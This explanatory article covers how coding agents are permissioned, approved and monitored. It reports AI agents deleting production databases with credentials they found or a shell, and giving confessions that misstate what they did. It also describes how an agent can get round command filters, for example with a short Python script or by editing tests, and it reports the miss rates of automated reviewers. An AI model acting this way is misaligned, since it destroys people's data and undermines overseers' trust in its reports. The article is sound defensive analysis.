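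Several of these parties could each have prevented the loss on its own. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, and Cursor could have blocked the request. Railway probably had the easiest fix, because its dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, while its API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately. Within days of the loss, Railway added the same delay to the API.

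### The agents' confessions

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and claimed it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this reply as the agent's on-the-record statement. In the Replit case, the agent said it had "panicked", and SaaStr and several news reports repeated the word.

Neither confession is evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. By then, Crane's conversation included the deletion, the rules and a demand to know why the agent had broken them. An apology that matches each rule to a mistake is a likely continuation, whatever led to the original command. Replit's agent also wrote that the data couldn't be recovered, which Lemkin found to be false.

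The agent's request, the token's permissions and how Railway handled the request are better evidence than the agent's confession. Silverlock likewise recommends that the software controlling access record what happened, because an attacker who can influence an agent's actions can also influence its account of them. Someone who believes the confession might add another rule against guessing, which Crane's project already had, whereas starting from the request would lead them to examine the token.

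Crane also expected to be told that he should have used a better model, but he was already paying for Anthropic's flagship. Nine months earlier, shortly after losing his own database, Lemkin had predicted that coding agents would be "awesome" in six to nine months. Three months after the PocketOS deletion, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. These few incidents can't establish a failure rate, and newer agents may make this mistake less often, but anyone who gave them unrestricted access on that assumption still had live data at risk.

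### What each limit stops and what it costs

An agent with a read-only login can't use it to change or delete anything. It can diagnose a fault in live data but has to leave the correction to someone else. It can still leak data, for example by copying a customer table into an email. Oso's *How to Prevent Over-Permissioned Agents* (2026), from a company that sells authorisation software, also warns that some calls labelled "read" have side effects, such as sending a notification. Read-only access to live data would have saved Lemkin's database. It would not have protected PocketOS if Crane had applied it only to the agent's own login, because the agent used a different credential.

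If an agent's credential works for only one task in one environment, mistaking production for staging does no serious harm, because production rejects the staging login. This limit also hinders work that spans both environments, such as comparing test results with live data. It has to cover every credential the agent can find, because an agent with a narrow login that can read a file containing a more powerful token also has that token's permissions.

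Expiry disables credentials that people have forgotten. Crane's token was for an occasional chore. If it had expired an hour after he last needed it, the agent could not have used it. However, short-lived credentials interrupt long jobs, and a task that runs every night needs software to issue a new one each time. Expiry would not have helped Lemkin, because his agent was using access that it needed for its current work.

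Caps on amount or number are useful where a small mistake is tolerable and a large one isn't. A customer service agent with a £50 refund limit can't send someone £5,000, but a customer who is owed £80 has to wait for a person. The total also needs a limit, since forty wrong refunds of £50 cost £2,000. Caps on the number of requests stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, but they wouldn't have helped at PocketOS, where one request deleted one volume. In the Replit case, a cap would have had to apply to the number of records affected, because a single database command can remove a whole table.

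An allowlist blocks every action it doesn't name, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. In Oso's example, an agent may create tickets in one project, fill in three fields and choose from three severity levels. But an allowlist also blocks useful actions that nobody foresaw, and handling unforeseen situations is a large part of why people use agents.

The list also has to describe actions in enough detail. Suppose PocketOS had allowed its agent to contact only approved internet addresses, including Railway's. Requests to change a domain and to delete a volume go to the same Railway address and differ only in their contents, so a filter that checks addresses would let both through.

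A sandbox protects outside systems only if nothing inside it gives the agent access to them. If PocketOS had given the agent a copy of its project folder on a separate machine, but left the token in the folder and the internet connection on, the agent could still have deleted the live volume. Removing both would have prevented the deletion, but it would also have stopped the agent from downloading software packages or investigating a fault that appears only with live data.

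Some actions can be permanently off limits. Prisma, a software company whose tools manage changes to databases, proposes in *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* to remove the reset command from its product so that neither agents nor people can run it. Developers would then have to wipe test databases another way. An agent could also do this if its database login still allowed deletion, so the login or the database has to enforce the ban too. Cursor's rule against destructive commands was part of the prompt, so it did not make those commands impossible to run.

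Delayed deletion lets an agent delete data but leaves time to restore it. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. The delay interferes with little work, mainly freeing storage or erasing sensitive data immediately. Someone has to notice the mistake in time, as Crane did within minutes. A 48-hour delay probably won't save a table that the accounts department opens once a quarter. A delay on deletion also can't recall an email or undo a leak. For such actions, a company can require human approval beforehand, though this is only as reliable as the approver is attentive.

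In the Replit case, an agent login without write access to live data would have stopped the deletion. In the PocketOS case, a token that could only manage domains would have done so. With a delay in Railway's API, the PocketOS deletion would still have started, but Crane could have cancelled it the same afternoon.

### When one permission includes almost all the others

The PocketOS agent had no tool for deleting volumes, but it had a shell, a program that runs typed commands. It could use the shell to run curl, a common program for sending web requests, and send Railway the token and the delete request.

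The single permission to run commands lets an agent do almost anything the user's account can do on the machine, including reading saved passwords, writing programs and connecting to other computers. A code interpreter, which runs whatever code the agent writes, raises the same problem.

An agent can get around filters that block or allow commands by name. If an engineer blocks the standard command for deleting files, the agent can delete the same files with a three-line Python script. If the engineer allows only the command that runs the project's tests, the agent can still run arbitrary code by editing the tests. An agent can do this without being hostile, because trying another command when one fails is normal and often what the user wants.

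Some permitted commands are also dangerous in themselves. The program Terraform, for example, creates and removes cloud servers according to configuration files. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code ran Terraform during a server migration and deleted the production systems and backups of Alexey Grigorev, who runs a site for data engineers. An allowlist for that migration would presumably have included Terraform, which can build or destroy a server depending on the rest of the command and the configuration files.

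One solution is to replace the shell with a fixed set of tools, such as one that runs the tests and another that publishes to staging. These tools limit an agent only if it has no other way to reach the service. Abdelwahab recommends a Railway service that offers agents predefined tools, and his claim that an agent using it can't go rogue is too strong, since the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer interfaces with a shell and a token. Fixed tools also make a coding agent much less useful, because fixing an unfamiliar fault often takes commands that nobody listed in advance.

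The alternative is to keep the shell and restrict what the agent can reach through it. The agent gets its own user account, which can open the project's files but not the programmer's saved credentials. Its internet traffic passes through a checkpoint that blocks unapproved requests. Silverlock argues for checks on both tool calls and network traffic, because controlling the tools achieves little if the agent can open any connection. In his design, the surrounding software also holds a secret key that the credential needs to work, and the model never receives that key. This approach takes more work to set up than a list of commands, and the agent can reach any file or connection that the engineers overlook.

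Oso suggests asking how much damage a single incorrect tool call could do. For an agent with a shell, answering that means listing everything its account can read, run and connect to. At PocketOS, even before the agent had done anything, one incorrect call could have caused the loss of all the live data.

### Why broad access outlasts the prototype

Wide permissions usually start as a way to get something working. In the typical sequence Oso describes, a team builds a demonstration, the agent's tool calls fail because it lacks permission, and the quickest fix is a more powerful credential. The team intends to narrow the credential later, but the demonstration succeeds and the agent goes into use with the credential unchanged.

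After that, nothing forces the team to revisit the decision. The excess access, like a command missing from a list of forbidden ones, goes unnoticed until the agent misuses it. Narrowing the credential is also risky for whoever does it, because the team may not know which permissions the agent relies on, and a permission unused for months may be needed in a rare emergency.

Poor design adds to the problem. Crane didn't know how much his token could do, and Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process steered people towards the widest option. A safer option also does little good if customers don't know that it exists. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started after the incident, one user was still wishing for tokens with a limited scope.

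### Credentials made for one task

Silverlock proposes issuing new access for each task, so that nobody has to narrow it later. His example is an agent that checks a finance team's records every night. Somebody first writes a template for the job, which allows the agent to fetch one report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk about certain problems and post a summary to one channel. When a run starts, the software grants only the access that both the template and the permissions of the person or service behind the task allow. This access lasts ten minutes. The agent can't gain broader access during the run, even with a person's approval, because that requires a new task.

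The software can also reduce the agent's access during a run. The payment report is sensitive, so the software closes the connections to the processor and its support desk before giving the agent the report. In Silverlock's example, an attacker has hidden an instruction in one of the ledgers telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey but can't, because the connection is closed. The same restriction would block a legitimate question to the support desk, and Silverlock acknowledges that crude rules will block harmless work along with attacks.

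Parts of this already exist as internet standards. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published in 2020, lets software swap a broad token for a narrower one. DPoP, a 2023 standard, ties a token to a secret key, so a copied token doesn't work without it. If Railway had required DPoP, the token the agent found wouldn't have worked on its own.

But DPoP doesn't limit what a valid token can do. Its proof covers the address and type of a request but not the contents, and the instruction to delete the volume was in the contents. The software that receives the request has to check those separately. AAuth, a newer standard that was still a draft in July 2026, covers agents' identities and their permission to use particular tools.

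Silverlock supports the full design with a worked example rather than results from companies that have used it, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network services the design would need. He says the design doesn't yet handle an agent shared by people with different permissions. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob isn't, an agent that has read them for Alice could reveal them to Bob. Limiting the agent to what both are allowed to see avoids this, but then it can't help Alice with revenue.

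Templates suit the nightly finance job because somebody can describe it in advance. A request to "fix the login bug" is harder because nobody knows which files and services the repair involves until the agent has investigated. A template written beforehand will tend to be too narrow to finish the job or too broad to offer much protection. A programmer can split the work, giving the agent read-only access to find the fault and a second, narrower credential to repair it, but then has to stop in the middle to decide what the second one should allow.

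## Human approval and how often it catches errors

An agent with narrow permissions can still make mistakes. For example, an agent that is allowed to delete remote branches can delete the wrong ones. How well human approval prevents this depends on the approver's catch rate, the share of harmful actions they refuse. In a large experiment by Anthropic, people refused about one in seven harmful actions.

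### Being asked and being able to judge

Human approval of an agent's action is useful only if the approver knows what the action will do, has time to check it, is competent to judge it and is free to refuse.

In the branch example, the programmer would have enough information if the prompt listed the fourteen branches that match the pattern, each with its author and the date of its last change. But if three of them belong to a colleague, checking means messaging them and waiting for a reply, and a programmer with a noon deadline may not wait. Users may also lack the competence to judge a request. Someone who knows nothing about databases can't tell from Replit's warning about a deleted column whether the column matters.

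Every approval prompt has a button for refusing, so it is easy to overlook whether employees are free to use it. If a manager counts finished tasks, each refusal counts slightly against the employee, while accepting usually has no bad consequences for them.

The approver knows what they meant by a request, while even a very skilled agent has to infer it. If a programmer asks an agent to delete "old branches", only the programmer knows whether that meant the local ones. A programmer who understands Git less well than the agent can still catch a misread request, as long as the approval prompt describes in plain words what the command will delete and where.

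### Steps, plans and interruptions

A person who approves each action sees the exact command just before it runs, but there are many commands, and each one shows little of what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the repeated prompts. This is usually called approval fatigue.

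Claude Code's Plan Mode requires approval once, at the start, when the agent presents a plan that the user can edit before accepting. In the branch example, a plan to "delete every branch on the shared server that nobody has changed for six months" would reveal the agent's assumptions about where to delete and what "old" means. The programmer could correct either one before the agent acted.

A plan covers only what the agent expects to do, and Anthropic notes that agents often run into things their plans didn't cover. A plan written before the PocketOS agent's run would not have mentioned the deletion, because the agent decided on it partway through. Approving a plan therefore protects against this kind of accident only if something other than the agent detects when the agent departs from the plan.

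The user can also let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This takes the least effort when the work goes well, and it suits mistakes that build up slowly or can be undone. It does not help against a single fast, irreversible command. Railway deleted the PocketOS volume in nine seconds, for example. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that the median turn in Claude Code (one uninterrupted stretch of work by the agent) lasted about 45 seconds. The work is even harder to follow when an agent hands parts of it to other agents that run at the same time.

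### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

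The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
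| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and software. A company that adds a habitual human click to an automated check therefore can't reliably estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the two separate rates.

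Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through prompts faster from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

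With so many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger problem, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and some may reasonably have thought that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A programmer would probably refuse more often if a command would wipe her own company's database, though the experiment can't show how much more. Anthropic says the testers were professionals but doesn't say how well they knew shell commands, so they may have missed some of the dangerous commands because they didn't understand them, rather than because they weren't paying attention.

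The results also leave out the false block rate, the share of harmless commands that each side refused. Without it, a useless reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer, paid for the study, and published it in the post announcing that the reviewer would become the default. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether they happened to favor the automated reviewer.

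Some evidence from real use points the same way. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves. People working on live databases may have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

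On 14 August, auto mode replaced the approval of each action as the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It had warned in an earlier engineering post that auto mode's reviewer is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes. The experiment compares the reviewer with people clicking through prompts as they ordinarily would. Nobody was asked to be careful, so it does not show how well a careful person would do.

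### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. An attentive programmer refuses those 10 and another 20 she doesn't want, so she approves 97%. A second programmer refuses 30 requests at random and also approves 97%, but he will probably catch none of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if so, a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Because approval rates can't distinguish the two programmers, a test needs requests already known to be dangerous, which the experiment provided.

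The approval rate can also change for reasons unrelated to attention. Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%. The rate might have risen to 97% because users have become less careful, because the agent now proposes better commands, or because the software asks about different things.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, thirteen times the rate for single actions. Anthropic interprets this as closer scrutiny, and it is good evidence that people don't approve everything they are shown. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one before work starts requires little more than a second draft. Some rejections must be requests for small changes, such as doing the tests first. Anthropic doesn't report planting dangerous steps in plans to see whether users reject them, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

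The settings that users choose are more revealing, because users change them deliberately. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an entire programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of all users with a very broad rule could be about 48% or about 24%.

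62% of users have at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Anthropic also reports that its customer Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

Some of these people may have good reasons, since an agent in a sandbox with no access to anything valuable can safely run without prompts. Anthropic's figures don't separate those sessions from reckless ones. But a company that lists human approval among its safeguards should check its employees' settings before their approval rate, because human approval can't catch any errors in a session without prompts.

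### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy covers a period when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

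Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave the change less weight, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still interrupted only 9% of turns.

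It isn't clear that the extra interruptions catch more errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Stopping an agent because it is slow shows that the user is paying attention, but it doesn't prevent any harm.

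Experience may not be the cause of the change either. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's defaults steer new users towards approving each action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from those who gave up after ten. Nearly all of this is software work, where a user can check the result by running tests, which isn't possible for someone overseeing an agent that drafts contracts.

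Anthropic also examined agents that its customers had built on its models. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where errors may be hardest to spot. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The agent can also stop and ask the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking takes up the user's attention only when the agent is unsure, which is sensible if the agent can tell when it is unsure. The Princeton results give limited reason to rely on this, because several agents' confidence barely distinguished their successes from their failures. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right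 moments.

Anthropic suggests that users give agents less autonomy than the models could handle. It also argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its argument is still strong, given how testers performed after 50 prompts. The evidence that interrupting agents works better is weaker, because the study counted interruptions and not the errors they prevented.

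### Older research on watching machines

Researchers studied how people oversee machines, in aviation and other settings, for decades before coding agents existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency, in which people check an automated system too little, appears when other tasks compete for their attention. A programmer who answers permission prompts while doing other work is in that position. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

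The same review covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This bias leads people to follow wrong advice, as when a tester approves a dangerous command, and to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. The second mistake becomes more likely once an automated reviewer takes over answering the permission prompts, since a user who sees no block may assume nothing went wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so a banner reminding users to read each command carefully is unlikely to help much.

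*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) summarises Bainbridge's 1983 explanation of why overseeing a machine is difficult. Organisations tend to adopt a machine because it outperforms people, and then ask the same people to check it, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Automating part of a task can also make the remaining parts harder and erode the operator's skills. Programmers who leave all their Git commands to an agent, for example, will presumably get worse at reading them.

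Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong for many approvals of agents' actions. Checking fourteen branch names against what you wanted is easier than writing a pattern to find them, and the agent has access to your intentions only through what you typed. Her argument applies better to an approver who has to decide whether a long migration script is correct.

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges overruled their risk-assessment software, but frequently to detain defendants it had recommended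 for release. Requiring people to disagree more often would fix only the first of these errors. Explanations don't reliably help either, because in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

In one of the few encouraging cases in Green's article, staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. Most of his examples concern predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when the decision is made. An approver can often check what an agent's command will do before it runs. Green's evidence is therefore a warning that approval may miss agents' errors, and the experiment with the 1,053 testers comes closer to measuring how often it does.

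His other objection is that a nominal human check reassures the public that a flawed system is safe and makes the person doing the check responsible for its failures. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. If Cursor had asked Crane to approve the volume deletion, and he had accepted it as his sixtieth prompt of the day, he would have been even easier to blame, and PocketOS would still have lost its data.

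Green wants agencies to give evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. A company can gather such evidence about its own approvers by occasionally showing them dangerous commands that will not run, as Anthropic's vendor did, and counting how many they refuse. It should also count refusals of harmless commands, because an approver who refuses everything isn't judging the commands either.

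### Effective oversight in EU law

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk AI system in a form that lets human overseers understand its abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The safe state matters especially for agents, because stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database in worse condition than letting the agent finish.

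According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover information, competence and the power to refuse. Neither mentions time to review, though a court might interpret "support" to include it. Asking someone to accept a command without explaining it would be hard to reconcile with either article.

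Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent the bias, awareness alone will achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two people to verify a match separately. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so the second person adds less protection than a fully independent check would.

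None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the first date was originally 2 August 2026. Annex III covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but not every system in those areas counts as high-risk. Article 14 might well cover an agent that screens job applicants, but ordinarily not one that tidies up code branches. For most coding agents, the article therefore provides a useful definition but imposes no obligation.

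### Fewer requests, better explained

Defenders of human approval can reply that most of this evidence concerns approval done badly. A person who sees a hundred terse prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless, is unlikely to judge them well. Approval should work better when people are asked about only a few important decisions and the software explains them well.

There is some indirect support for this. Users push back on plans far more often than on single commands, and the testers caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as they did after 50 prompts. Even early on, however, they caught only 17%, so cutting the number of prompts won't be enough if the remaining ones are just as hard to judge.

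It looks feasible for agents to ask for approval less often. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls from its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day would need approval for about eight of them if only irreversible calls required it. Irreversibility is a rough guide, because some irreversible actions are trivial and some reversible ones, such as taking a shop's website offline for an afternoon, are expensive. Someone also has to identify the irreversible calls beforehand, which is hard when a destructive request looks much like a harmless one, as it did at PocketOS.

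With eight requests a day, the software has time to explain each one. For the branch deletion, it could list the matching branches, mark those that contain unmerged work or belong to someone else, and state whether anyone could restore them. It could also ask the programmer which branches she wants to delete before showing her the agent's selection. Green describes having people commit to a preliminary answer first as one of the more promising ways to improve their judgement of a machine's output. If she answers "only my local ones" and the agent has selected fourteen branches on the shared server, the mismatch is obvious even if she is tired. Each review then takes a minute or two instead of a second, which is practical for eight requests a day but not for two hundred.

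## Automated review and monitoring of agents' actions

If a person approves only the eight irreversible calls in every thousand, the other 992 run without anyone checking them first, and some can still do expensive damage. A company can have software check those calls instead. An automated reviewer decides whether a tool call runs, so it can prevent harm. Monitoring starts after the agent has acted, so it can only limit the harm. An alarm that took a minute to go off would not have saved PocketOS's volume, which was deleted in nine seconds. The same alarm would work well on an agent that pays out a wrong refund every hour, because someone could stop it after the first one.

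### How auto mode reviews a tool call

Anthropic has published a detailed account of auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, including its error rates. Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers and reviews only the third, which includes shell commands. Searches, edits to project files, and anything the user's settings allow run without review.

Users' own settings could easily have bypassed the reviewer. Many Claude Code users, for example, had written rules that let the agent run any Python program, so the reviewer would never have received the commands that could do the most damage. Auto mode therefore ignores very broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete.

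The reviewer is a language model that works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows a call, the call runs. Otherwise, the model gets the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Most calls pass the filter, so this slower check rarely delays ordinary work.

The reviewer first compares the call with more than twenty block rules. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. It then checks for exceptions, such as installing a software package that the project already lists. Last, it checks whether the user authorised the action. By default, the reviewer trusts only the project's own repository, which holds the files and their history. A company has to list its other servers in the settings,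 or the reviewer may treat an upload to one of them as a leak.

The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's commentary or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removes the commentary so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removes the results because a file or web page may contain text planted to hijack the agent. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

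If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, a reviewer that isn't shown the results can't check whether the agent found that number on the cluster or made it up.

The agent still reads the results, so a separate program scans them for hijacking attempts and adds a warning to the agent's input when it finds one. Auto mode needs another check when an agent hands work to a second agent. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's request would normally be, so everything in them looks authorised. The reviewer checks the instructions at the hand-off, while it can still compare them with what the human asked for. When the work comes back, the reviewer checks everything the second agent did, but it can only attach a warning.

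### Fewer false blocks, more misses

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how the fast filter performs alone and how the full reviewer performs with the slower check added.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Harmful actions missed (52 real overeager actions) | Harmful actions missed (1,000 artificial data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

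The slower check reviews only the calls that the filter stops, so it can release calls but can't block additional ones. Adding it was bound to reduce false blocks, but it could only increase misses or leave them unchanged. It released about 95% of the harmless calls that the filter had stopped, and about 11% of the overeager actions.

For an agent that makes 10,000 calls, ten of them overeager, the filter alone would stop about nine of the ten and roughly 850 harmless calls. The full reviewer would stop about eight of the ten and 40 harmless calls. The full reviewer therefore lets through about one more harmful action but makes about 810 fewer false blocks. That trade-off is good for most coding, since the agent has to retry after each false block, but bad if the extra action deletes a live database.

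The slower check also makes it practical to limit the number of blocks. Auto mode returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 235 calls at a false block rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 calls at 0.4%. An agent that reaches the limit much sooner has probably been attempting something it shouldn't, although retrying a harmless call in several forms could also produce a run of blocks.

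The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample may also make the reviewer look better than it is. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the fast filter, which tends to make the filter perform better on them than on new ones.

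Auto mode missed only 11% of the commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous. Overeager actions are harder to recognise because they resemble ordinary problem-solving. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It says auto mode is a big improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for someone who carefully approved every action.

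### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes proposed for review), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The request was related to the action but didn't authorise overwriting anything. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as approval of the new one.

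Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. People rarely spell out what they are authorising, so a reviewer that demanded explicit consent for every step would block much of the work that users want. Asking the user one question could often settle whether a request included a force-push.

For an independent test reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the request didn't specify which resources the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the harmful ones (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

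That figure is partly due to the design of auto mode, which allows edits to project files without review. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. Among the 160 actions that were reviewed, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones. It blocked the other 29.7%, along with 31.9% of the harmless ones, which is no better than blocking at random.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks are so different. They deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic's 52 actions came from its employees' everyday work. They also ran their test in April, before Anthropic made several improvements. Even so, a team whose members type vague requests should not count on a 17% miss rate. It can probably reduce misses by having people name the branches or servers they mean.

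By August, Anthropic had made some decisions less dependent on consent. The reviewer now has instructions never to approve sending code or passwords outside, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer also gets more information, such as a list of what has changed in the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. This helps it judge how much damage a command would do, but not whether the user agreed to it.

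### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI released a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without review. Auto-review checks only requests to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a website.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automated review with 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Of the other 720, the automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, the agent would have had to interrupt someone for all 720.

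In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions. This figure isn't comparable with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones. OpenAI did so because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test on. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves. The remaining 0.9% is roughly an upper limit on its false block rate for such requests, since users may have approved some that they should have refused.

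OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what a reviewer should receive. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer gets the results of tool calls and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it could check where a job number came from. But the extra material and lookups give misleading text more ways to reach the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled it into approving commands. Anthropic found that less material works better, but only for its own reviewer on its own small test set, so the finding doesn't settle the question for Codex.

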